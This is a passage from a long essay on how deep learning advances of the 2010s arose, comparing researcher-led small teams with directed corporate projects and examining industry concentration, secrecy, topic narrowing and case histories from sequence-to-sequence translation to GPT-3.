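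The larger weakness is that the argument compares two organisations that differed in much more than how they allocated chips. OpenAI was small and had no products to protect. Google held back Meena, its internal chatbot, and credits cannot explain that decision. OpenAI also had Radford, whose interest in Transformers nobody had planned, and in 2019 it gained a wealthy partner. Any of these differences could account for part of OpenAI's lead.

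A better test would look at concentrated projects that failed, but accounts of this period mention few of them. The Dota project had mixed results. It succeeded at the game but did little to bring about general AI by the route its makers first had in mind. Luan has also become less confident that one big success leads to the next. He told Unsupervised Learning that he once expected the leader in text models to go on to win in images, reasoning and agents, but he has seen "so little compounding" because the labs are all trying similar ideas.

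John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, gives a reason to doubt that large projects were necessary. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that in 2018 or 2019, a few people with full hindsight could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He mentions nanoGPT, a compact program written by one person that trains language models on a single machine.

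Schulman's estimate relies heavily on hindsight. People in 2018 did not know which data to collect, how much compute to spend or whether the result would be worth having, and they learned much of this from GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling experiments. The estimate is a guess about something that never happened, but if he is even roughly right, a small team in 2018 mainly lacked the knowledge of what to build, and OpenAI's large projects were an expensive way to get it.

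## The view that corporate concentration closed an open field

Critics of the large technology companies think the turning point came when fewer people could afford to take part in the research or read its results. In 2012 two students won the leading image recognition contest with a pair of gaming cards, and anyone could then use their code. Ten years later only a handful of companies could train the strongest models, and most of them had stopped explaining how they did it. These critics think it matters little how a company plans its research. In their view, a centrally planned lab that published everything would have kept the field more open than a lab of free researchers who published nothing.

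Yoshua Bengio, who stayed at the University of Montreal when many of his peers joined companies, complained in 2019 that power, expertise and data were "all concentrated in the hands of a few companies". *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) quotes this remark and compares it with the publication record.

### Who gained and lost places at the conferences

The two researchers collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had barely touched, such as software engineering and the theory of algorithms.

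They wanted to know how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences if the ImageNet result of 2012 had not happened. Their method, called generalised synthetic control, finds trends that the non-AI conferences share, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and projects the AI conferences forward on that basis. The estimated effect is the average gap after 2012,

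effect = mean of (Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ)

where Yᵢₜ is the number of papers a group actually had at AI conference i in year t, and Ŷᵢₜ is the projected number.

| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the projection |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
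| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The gap for technology companies was small until about 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Companies gained papers mainly by working with universities. Each year they added about 41 joint papers and eight papers of their own per conference. They gained six times as many papers with top-50 universities as with those ranked 301 to 500.

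Two checks support the method. It showed no effect at software engineering conferences, and none when Ahmed and Wahed used 2009 as a false date for the shock. The university figures are less stable. With a different university ranking, the top 50's gain falls from 40 papers to 19, and the loss at ranks 301 to 500 could be due to chance. The loss at ranks 201 to 300 remains, at about 15 papers.

The evidence for a link to computing power is weaker still. Anything else that affected AI after 2012 but not the rest of computer science would produce the same gap, including the companies' sudden commercial interest and the salaries they offered. The main direct evidence is that the technology companies' papers use more deep learning vocabulary.

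The conferences had not been open to everyone before, either. Over those 20 years, historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions in the United States together had 3,173 papers at the ten AI conferences, fewer than Microsoft's 3,302. The rise of deep learning had no measurable effect on the historically Black institutions, which already had few papers there.

### Where new researchers and professors went

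In Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, the same two researchers and Neil Thompson of MIT summarise a study they published in 2023. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Companies in the life sciences hired between 30% and 40% over the same period.

Later figures show a partial reversal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, puts the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada 22% higher in 2024 than in 2022, with all of the growth going to academia. The number hired by industry stayed about the same, so industry's share fell. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, using the same report, puts that share at a peak of 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024. The report describes the share itself as having "stayed flat", but this description fits the number of hires instead. For every 100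 new AI PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and companies hired 77 of the 100 and about 77 of the 122.

The fall may already be over. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys doctoral departments in all computing subjects. Among US departments that reported every year, industry's share of new PhDs with a known job fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025, almost exactly its 2020 level. AI is the largest specialty among these graduates, but the figures combine all specialties.

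Companies also hired professors. According to Brookings, the number of AI professors companies recruited from US universities rose eightfold after 2006. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, whose work Ahmed and Wahed cite, counted 180 professors hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That is only about 12 a year, but each professor would have trained many students. The count overstates the loss when a professor kept a university post, as LeCun and Hinton did. Gofman and Jin also found that these departures led to fewer local start-ups.

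### Who builds the largest models

Company researchers co-authored 22% of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2000 and 38% in 2020, so universities still contributed to most of the literature. Companies' share of the largest models rose more sharply, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to a count published by Brookings. Across 20 benchmarks, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

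Money explains much of this. US federal agencies spent about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national computing service grew 25-fold after 2013, and the service could meet only a fifth of it. By 2021 companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out, as one might fear. Many researchers told Ahmed's team that they had dropped lines of research because they lacked the chips and engineers to compete, according to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, which cites the Financial Times.

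The imbalance continued in 2025, when companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models counted by Stanford HAI and universities working alone made one. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, favouring those that advance the state of the art or attract many citations, so the list covers leading models rather than the whole field. Tsinghua University has four models on the list and the University of Illinois three, so most of these were joint projects.

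Outsiders with much smaller models can sometimes keep up. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released a model with 32 billion weights that did about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many. It did so by choosing and cleaning its training text more carefully, which shows that performance does not depend on chips alone, though few universities could afford even that project.

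### Whether the range of topics narrowed

Another complaint is that companies have made AI research narrower. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured this using 1.84 million papers posted on a public preprint server up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers by their vocabulary, then sorted them into more than 500 topics with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together.

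They used three measures of diversity, each calculated in three ways. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, is

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large when papers rarely combine the two. If two unrelated topics at a distance of 1 each have half of the research, D is 0.5, counting the pair in both orders. If one of them grows to 90%, D falls to 0.18.

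Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from about 2017, both by this index and by a simpler measure of how evenly papers fall across topics. By a measure that ignores each topic's popularity, diversity rose and levelled off earlier. The result held when the team changed its definition of AI, its topic model and the number of papers per year.

Companies entered the field while its range of topics was still growing, which fits poorly with the critics' view. Researchers kept applying deep learning to new subjects for several years after it became dominant. The later stall in that growth is also weaker evidence for the critics than a decline would be. However, the data end in 2020, before the chatbot boom.

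In random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, Klinger and colleagues found that those with a company author covered a narrower range of subjects than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and GPUs, while universities did more on medical scans, epidemics and the law. The gap is much less clear between individual organisations. Among 188 of them, being a company was a statistically significant predictor of narrower research in only five of 18 versions of the calculation. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest, but so were MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

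Companies may still have narrowed the field by setting an example for other researchers. Company papers were cited about twice as often as others, even after the team adjusted for year and topic, and 60% of company papers had a university co-author. The team did not test whether researchers changed direction after citing a company's paper or working with a company.

Researchers may also have converged because the method worked. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the variety in universities may have come from inertia, or from a lack of the skills and equipment to use newer techniques. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) describe two waves of convergence, first to deep learning from about 2015 and then to the Transformer. By 2022 the Transformer led the rankings in language, image recognition and speech, but they doubt that this proves it is the best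 possible design. Spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, use much less energy but have never caught on, largely because they run badly on standard chips. But convergence also lets a specialist in images read a paper on language, which once required training in linguistics.

Outside AI, the use of deep learning grew exponentially in all the sciences and all over the world, according to Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier's *Deep Learning in Science* (2020). In health research, papers that used it combined knowledge from different areas in less novel ways but drew more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. So as research within AI narrowed, many more people in other fields could use its results.

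### What companies stopped disclosing

When Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, they described the whole design and reported that the largest version had trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020 still gave the model's size and training compute. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

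Withholding technical details has become normal among leading developers. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most demanding models. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has no earlier open period for comparison. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without any. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and released it as open source for four. Fudan University, commenting on the same survey, notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, fell from 58 to 40.

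Google's own researchers also face new publication rules, which are stricter than Shazeer's remark about publishing slightly less would suggest. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Outsiders mainly lose the details they would need to rebuild the strongest models.

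Secrecy also weakens the benchmark system. The ImageNet contest expected its winners to explain their methods, so other teams could learn from them. Today, rivals who see a high score know that the result is possible, but they often have to guess how the winner achieved it.

### The contraction of Facebook AI Research

LeCun's lab, Facebook AI Research, published freely and became one of the most productive in the field. According to Stanford HAI, its parent company, Meta, has made 86 notable models since 2014, more than any organisation except Google, but only three of them in 2025.

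In October of that year Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, some of them in LeCun's old lab, but spared the new group building its next large models. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence.

In these events, a company moved its money from open-ended research to one large goal, which supports Luan's account of the period at least as well as the critics'. The events also made researchers available to work elsewhere. LeCun took his ideas out of a large company, as did the Google researchers who left to pursue board games or reinforcement learning. But to develop those ideas he needs investors who will pay for chips, which the two students in Toronto did not need.

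### Open years that companies paid for

The critics' account fits the years they admire less well, because from about 2013 companies themselves produced much of what outsiders could read and use, including the Transformer, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Companies shared this work only as long as it served their interests. University research was open before 2013, but few people wanted to read it. The openness that disappeared was therefore partly a corporate policy that lasted less than ten years.

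Some companies still share their models and methods. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were offered through paid access over the internet, the most common arrangement. The next most common was to let anyone download the weights and use them without restriction. Chinese firms are prominent among the developers who release weights, including Alibaba, which made 11 of the year's notable models, and DeepSeek, which made four. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number of weights (671 billion), the training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the GPU time (about 2.8 million hours). A company with thousands of chips can therefore still publish how it used them. However, most of these developers do not release their training code, so outsiders can use and adapt the models but cannot fully reproduce them.

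DeepSeek's case is a reason to distinguish concentrated computing power, secrecy and narrower topics, which critics often treat as one development. They arose at different times. Large companies pulled away from most universities at the conferences from about 2016, while the range of topics was still growing, and withholding training code became usual only between 2020 and 2023. They also have different causes. Rising costs concentrated the chips, commercial rivalry encouraged secrecy, and the success of one method probably did most to narrow the topics.

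The proposed National AI Research Resource in the United States would spend $2.6 billion over six years on computing and data for academics, a sum that Brookings calls modest compared with what companies spend. It would let more people run experiments, but it could not make Google or OpenAI explain how they trained their models. Even if companies fully disclosed their methods, a university without the necessary chips would be unable to test them.

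## Who chose the problem in the main breakthroughs

The case for free research is stronger if researchers chose the problems behind the period's advances than if the problems came from benchmarks, employers or managers. The history of each advance helps to show who picked the problem, what practical aim or benchmark they had in mind, how many people did the work, how much compute they used, and whether managers assigned the resources. Author lists are the only common measure of team size, but they are crude because they can leave out engineers and include supervisors.

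### Sequence-to-sequence translation

Until 2014, the best translation programs looked up likely translations for short runs of words, and engineers tuned the many components separately. In September of that year, two groups published ways to do the whole job with one neural system.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used a pair of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. The first LSTM turns an English sentence of any length into a fixed list of 8,000 numbers, v. The second writes the French translation one word at a time, and each word depends on v and on the words already written:

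p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training raises this probability for the correct translations of 12 million sentences. When the team fed in the English words in reverse order, a single network's BLEU score rose from about 26 to 31, a large gain. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The team thinks reversal helped because it puts the first English words next to the first French ones, which makes the connection easier to learn.

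Five such networks together scored 34.8 on a public English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system. The best entry in that year's contest scored higher, at 37.0.

Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le wrote "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) at Google, but Le's account doesn't mention a manager choosing the project. He had been translating single words by matching lists of numbers that represented English and Spanish vocabulary, and he wanted to move on to sentences. Vinyals and Sutskever had similar ideas and knew how to train LSTMs, so the three worked together. The first translations were awful. Le was inclined to try more inventive methods, and he credits Sutskever with insisting on a bigger network and longer training instead. It took them about a year to get from the idea to a working system.

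Others had come close to the same idea. Sutskever and colleagues credit Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom with being the first to map a whole sentence to a list of numbers and then back into a sentence. Tomáš Mikolov, whose lists of numbers for words had prompted Le's experiments, says he thought of the approach before joining Google Brain and that he had mentioned it to Sutskever and Le.

Training one network took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs, so training all five would have taken about 400 GPU-days. The researchers were free to choose their test, and they picked this one partly because prepared data and a baseline system's output were publicly available.

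### Attention

The other group worked in Montreal. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed list of numbers was a bottleneck, since it has to hold a fifty-word sentence in the same space as a five-word one. Their network keeps a separate list, hⱼ, for each source word. Before writing the i-th French word, it gives every source word a score for relevance, uses the softmax formula to turn the scores into weights αᵢⱼ, and takes a weighted average of the lists:

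cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

If three source words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the network draws mostly on the first. It learns the scoring from the same translation examples, so nobody has to mark which English word matches which French one.

Attention improved the translation of long sentences. In one example, the network without attention mistranslated a doctor's "status as a health care worker" as his state of health, while the network with attention translated the sentence correctly. Over the whole test, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 with about the same training time, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.3, mainly because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

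The longest training run took 252 hours on one GPU, about a fortieth of the chip time used to train Google's five networks. Canadian public agencies and CIFAR supported the work, and a German company supported Bahdanau, who was at Jacobs University Bremen. Nothing suggests that any of these funders assigned the problem. But the Montreal and Google teams used the same 348 million words of French training text and the same test, and each cited the other's paper. Two groups with different employers independently chose the same problem, as the benchmark explanation predicts.

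### The managed project that followed

Neither paper gave Google a usable translation service. *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017) describes how the company built one. The project began in September 2015 and was expected to take three years, but it launched its first eight languages after 13.5 months. Training a model took a week on about 100 GPUs. Early versions took ten seconds to translate a sentence, and better algorithms and Google's TPU chips cut that to 0.2 seconds in two months.

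Translations between English and Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Turkish improved by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a quality scale from 0 to 6. Schuster says some of these gains matched those of the previous ten years combined. He also says many of the improvements took boring work, such as cleaning data and building new test sets. Researchers who choose their own problems have little reason to do such work, and a company that wants a product has to assign it to someone.

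### Residual networks

In image recognition, nearly everyone was pursuing the same goal by 2015. Networks with more layers kept winning the ImageNet contest, but beyond a certain depth extra layers made results worse, even on the training images. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found a simple remedy. They let the input of a small group of layers skip past it and added it back to the result:

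output = F(x) + x

The layers then have to learn only F, the change to make to x. If x is best left unchanged, they can push F towards zero and pass x along, which is easier than learning to copy it. The team trained networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as many as a leading design from the previous year. A combination of several networks had a top-5 error of 3.57% and won the 2015 contest.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* had four authors, all at Microsoft Research. Jian Sun, the group's senior member, told Microsoft's blog that they spent months trying ways to add layers and still get accurate results, and found this method after much trial and error. He told TechRadar, for its article *How Microsoft beat Google at understanding images with machine learning*, that they had used about 20 layers the year before.

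The benchmark probably mattered more here than any instruction from above. Earlier in 2015, according to Microsoft, the same group had reached an error of 4.94% on ImageNet, just below the estimated human error of 5.1%. *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a set of slides about the contest, plots the winning error for each year, including 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The slides also list first places in five contest events, with margins over the runner-up of 11% to 27% in four of them. Researchers who plot their progress this way already know what they are trying to improve, so the group's freedom was mostly in how to do it.

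The published training settings imply that training one 152-layer network took roughly 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or about 0.1 petaflop/s-days. That figure excludes the months of failed attempts, which probably used far more computation than the final run.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

AlphaGo is the clearest exception to the pattern of small groups following their curiosity. Go has too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to search them all, so DeepMind trained networks to narrow the search. A policy network learned to suggest likely moves from 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A value network learned to estimate from a position which side would win. During a game, the program used the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

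Silver, Huang and 18 colleagues described AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March. Training took about four weeks on 50 GPUs, about 50 times the GPU time of the Transformer's main run in 2017.

Even so, DeepMind's managers were backing a problem that their researchers already wanted to work on. David Silver, who led the research, had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go, and Aja Huang had built one of the strongest Go programs of its day. In December 2014 the two of them, with Sutskever and Chris Maddison, a Toronto student, published a network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time. After these four people had shown that the idea was promising, DeepMind gave it a large team, a great deal of hardware and a public match as its deadline.

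DeepMind applied the same way of working to biology with AlphaFold, using a different algorithm. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units it is made of. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had been interested in the problem since he was a student, and the company started work on it in 2016, soon after the match with Lee. The benchmark was CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

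In the 2018 CASP protein-structure competition, the first version of AlphaFold produced accurate shapes for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next best entrant managed 14. DeepMind then rebuilt the system under John Jumper. In 2020 the new version's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Its paper has 34 authors, and training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores.

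Hassabis assigned the resources as a manager, but he was also a researcher who had wanted to solve the problem for years. He chose AlphaFold freely, while a new member of the team would have been assigned to it. Lee's description of DeepMind as top-down is accurate, but the people at the top were scientists choosing scientific problems, unlike the business managers he feared at Google.

### The Transformer

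An LSTM has to finish one word before it can start the next, so it makes poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. The Transformer drops this step-by-step reading. Each word produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares every word's query with every other word's key to work out how relevant they are to each other, then gives each word a weighted average of the values:

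Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the lists for all the words, and d is the length of a key. This applies attention within a sentence as well as between two languages, and a GPU can compute it for all the words in parallel.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues published the design in June 2017 as *Attention Is All You Need*. It scored 28.4 for English to German, about two points above the previous best, which combined several networks. For English to French it scored 41.8 on the 2014 test sentences, seven points above the LSTMs from three years earlier. The larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. The strongest earlier system for French had needed about 50 times as many arithmetic operations to train. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's GPUs.

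"Attention Is All You Need" came from a team that formed without a plan. According to the Financial Times' *Transformers*, Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit were talking in a corridor at Google's headquarters in early 2017 about a new way to improve machine translation, which they had already been working on with Illia Polosukhin. Noam Shazeer and others joined, and the paper ended up with eight authors, including an intern. They came from both Google Brain and the wider Google Research, so no single manager had put them together. They described themselves as equal contributors and listed their names in random order.

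The Transformer was therefore bottom-up research with a clear practical purpose. Its inventors wanted better translation, and their employer ran a translation service with more than a billion users. In December 2017, Schuster, who worked on that service, listed attention-only models among the things to expect next from research. Lee counts the Transformer among Brain's projects that began as pure research, which is true only in the sense that nobody had demanded a product.

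Shazeer told Patel, in *25 years at Google*, that ideas of this kind were "in the air", but that "you need some group to go do it". He mentioned earlier networks that could look things up in a memory. The record supports him. Attention was almost three years old, and in May 2017 Facebook researchers had published a translation system that replaced LSTMs with convolutional networks, the kind used for images, also to process a sentence in parallel. Without the eight Google researchers, someone else would probably have reached a similar design, though perhaps a year or more later.

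Nobody could have ranked "Attention Is All You Need" among the century's most important papers when it appeared in 2017. By 2024, according to NVIDIA, other papers had cited it more than 100,000 times, and most of its authors had left Google to found companies. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever that the Transformer, which the paper introduced, became famous because people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Eight people invented the Transformer using a few machines, and larger, better-funded projects later showed how useful it was.

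### The sentiment neuron and GPT-1

GPT-1 led to GPT-3, the standard example of a lab concentrating its resources on one project, but it began as one researcher's interest. In April 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI published an LSTM trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training used no sentiment labels. With a small amount of labelled data, a simple classifier using the network's output judged film reviews correctly 91.8% of the time, a record on that test. Training the LSTM took a month on four GPUs.

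This is perhaps the purest example of basic research on the list. The researchers asked a general question about what a network learns from prediction alone, and later used the sentiment benchmark to measure an effect they had not planned.

Radford then replaced the LSTM with a Transformer. GPT-1, published in June 2018, had 117 million weights and learned by predicting the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. After a little more training on each language task, it beat the previous best results on nine of the 12 datasets the team tried. The paper had four authors, and the main training run took about a month on eight GPUs.

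There is less evidence about how GPT began than its later fame would suggest. The transcript of the Latent Space interview attributes to the interviewer the recollection that Radford came in "very obsessed with Transformers" and with using them to judge sentiment on Reddit. Luan agreed, but said he didn't quite remember whether he had overlapped with GPT-1. The recollection also merges two steps, because the sentiment neuron came out two months before the Transformer. According to Steven Levy's *What OpenAI Really Wants* (Wired, 2023), Radford first trained a model on two billion Reddit comments with little success, but OpenAI's leaders let him continue.

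They did so while OpenAI's main project was Dota, and Radford's small project became the basis of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Luan himself starts the story earlier, at Google, because OpenAI took the Transformer from a published paper.

### The cases side by side

| Advance | Who picked the problem | Aim or benchmark | Authors | Compute for the main training run | Did managers assign resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
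| ImageNet network, 2012 | Two students | ImageNet contest | 3 | 2 GPUs, 5–6 days | No |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 2014 | The researchers | Translation; public test | 3 | 8 GPUs, about 10 days for each of five networks | No sign of it |
| Attention, 2014 | The researchers | Translation; same test | 3 | 1 GPU, about 10 days | No |
| Residual networks, 2015 | A research group and its leader | ImageNet contest | 4 | About 0.1 petaflop/s-days per network | No sign of it beyond the group |
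| AlphaGo, 2014–2016 | Researchers, then DeepMind's leaders | Beating top Go players | 20 | 50 GPUs, about four weeks | Yes |
| Transformer, 2017 | The researchers | Better translation; public tests | 8 | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days | No |
| Sentiment neuron, 2017 | The researchers | None at first | 3 | 4 GPUs, one month | No |
| GPT-1, 2018 | One researcher | Better language understanding; 12 datasets | 4 | 8 GPUs, one month | Only by letting him continue |
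| AlphaFold, 2016–2020 | DeepMind's chief executive | CASP contest | 34 | 128 TPU cores, about 11 days (2020 version) | Yes |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI's leaders and researchers | A more capable general language model | 31 | About 3,640 petaflop/s-days | Yes |

Seven of the ten advances came from teams of three to eight people who chose the problem themselves, and all seven date from 2018 or earlier. This is good evidence for the participants' recollections of the period. These teams also needed little hardware. Training GPT-3 took more than 13,000 times as much compute as training the larger Transformer of 2017.

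The evidence that this research was "basic" is weaker. In eight of the ten cases, the researchers were trying to win a public contest, do well on a standard test or beat a famous opponent, and several of the problems had obvious commercial uses. Researchers mostly chose which existing problem to work on and how to approach it, which fits the benchmark explanation as well as the free inquiry one. The sentiment neuron is the clearest case of researchers trying something to see what would happen.

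Luan dates the turn to goal-directed projects to 2017, but a team of 20 was already working on AlphaGo in 2015. Large, managed research was therefore possible by the middle of the period. It was expensive, and it helped that Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so managers could tell whether the work was going well. Translation also had a usable measure of progress, but Google assigned a large team to it only after small teams had shown that neural networks worked.

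The ten cases are also less independent than they look. Sutskever was an author on six of them: the ImageNet network, sequence-to-sequence, AlphaGo, the sentiment neuron, GPT-1 and GPT-3. Vinyals worked on sequence-to-sequence translation and AlphaFold. Both researchers succeeded under free and directed arrangements, so part of an organisation's apparent effect may come from whom it hired.

### The projects that left no record

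All ten cases are successes, which makes them a poor guide to what works. Judging a method only from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed is survivor bias. The NeurIPS awards for older papers show how strong this selection is. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the committee made an exception and honoured two papers from 2014, one on sequence-to-sequence learning and one on a method for generating images. The conference had accepted about 400 papers that year, most of them also by small groups pursuing their own ideas.

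Shazeer told Patel that even a brilliant researcher's idea that seems certain to work has roughly a 2% chance of succeeding. At those odds, ten attempts produce at least one success about 18% of the time, and 100 attempts about 87% of the time. A field with thousands of researchers will therefore produce breakthroughs regularly even if nearly every project fails, and the researchers who succeed will be able to tell a convincing story about how the freedom to choose their problems led to their success.

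Counting breakthroughs can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 researcher-led projects succeed 2% of the time and ten directed projects succeed 20% of the time. The researcher-led projects will produce 20 breakthroughs and the directed ones two, although each directed project was ten times as likely to succeed. If each directed project also used 50 times as much compute, the researcher-led projects would produce five times as many breakthroughs for the same amount of compute. Which approach did better depends on whether success is measured per project or per unit of compute, and nobody has the real numbers.

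A few failures are on record, mostly because something else succeeded later. After their translation paper, Le and Vinyals trained an early chatbot, and Le spent a year trying to improve it. He made little progress because the program forgot what the user had said after a turn or two. People know about that year because the Transformer later made the project work, and it became Meena. Schuster's slides mention another failure in two lines. His team used reinforcement learning to try to improve translations, but human judges saw no difference in the results. That finding would hardly have made a paper.

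Persistence is hard to judge for the same reason. Sutskever told Patel that researchers need a firm belief about how things should be, because an experiment can fail from a programming error and the belief keeps them working. That belief helped him with the LSTMs, when the first translations were awful. But a researcher with an equally firm belief in a bad idea would have felt the same and wasted the year.

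A company can close a directed project without publishing anything and move its staff to the next one. OpenAI's robotics group is a partial exception. In 2019 OpenAI showed the group's robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, and in 2021 it disbanded the group. The closure received much less attention than the demonstration, which had made headlines. When projects that researchers choose themselves fail, they tend to leave at least a conference paper or a student's thesis.

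A fair comparison of researcher-led and goal-directed work would need a list of projects made when they started, before anyone knew the outcomes. Google Brain's chip market is a promising source because each large job needed credits. Google has not published the market's records, but if they survive, they could show how many people pooled their chips for an idea and how many of those ideas produced results.

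## Whether further progress needs open-ended research again

The small teams of the 2010s show what researchers could do when deep learning was new and experiments were cheap. It is unclear whether the same way of working would help now, when a leading company can spend billions of dollars a year on experiments. Some researchers think companies can keep improving their models by adding compute, data and engineers to existing methods. Others think those methods will stop producing improvements, and that progress again depends on new ideas that can't be produced on a schedule.

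### Sutskever's case for a new age of research

Ilya Sutskever set out the second view in his November 2025 interview with Patel. From 2012 to 2020, he said, researchers tinkered until something interesting happened. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws gave companies a recipe for better models, which was to scale up compute, data and network size together. He said companies loved this because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources".

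Sutskever thinks the recipe is reaching its limits because the supply of text is finite. He accepted that 100 times more compute would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. The scaling-law formula of 2020 gives his doubt some support, since it predicts that a hundredfold increase would lower a model's loss by only about a fifth. By late 2025, labs were also putting large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, and he had heard that they used more for this than for pre-training. He was reluctant to call that scaling and preferred to ask whether it was the most productive use of their chips.

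He also thinks the recipe made companies alike. Scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and the industry ended up with more companies than ideas. In the 1990s, he says, compute was the bottleneck because researchers had good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. Now labs have plenty of compute but lack ideas to test with it. As evidence, he points to the modest hardware used for AlexNet, the Transformer and residual networks. He says OpenAI's more recent o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering, was not the most compute-heavy project in the world either.

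He thinks the missing idea concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to something new. He compares today's models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does almost as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that labs make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. People need far less practice than models do. Noam Shazeer told Patel that a person has seen about a billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, almost 15,000 times as many.

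Sutskever says he has views on how to close this gap but can't discuss them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Outsiders know what he thinks is wrong with current models but not how he would fix it, which makes the most important part of his argument hard to assess.

Jeff Dean, who has more faith in scale, disagrees with him about data. He told Patel that he didn't believe the world was almost out of text, because models could learn more from the text that exists. They could, for example, make 100 passes over it with dropout, the AlexNet team's method of switching off random units, though that would take a great deal of compute. Dean also wants better training objectives, which would put more emphasis on the words that follow "the answer is" than on the word "the".

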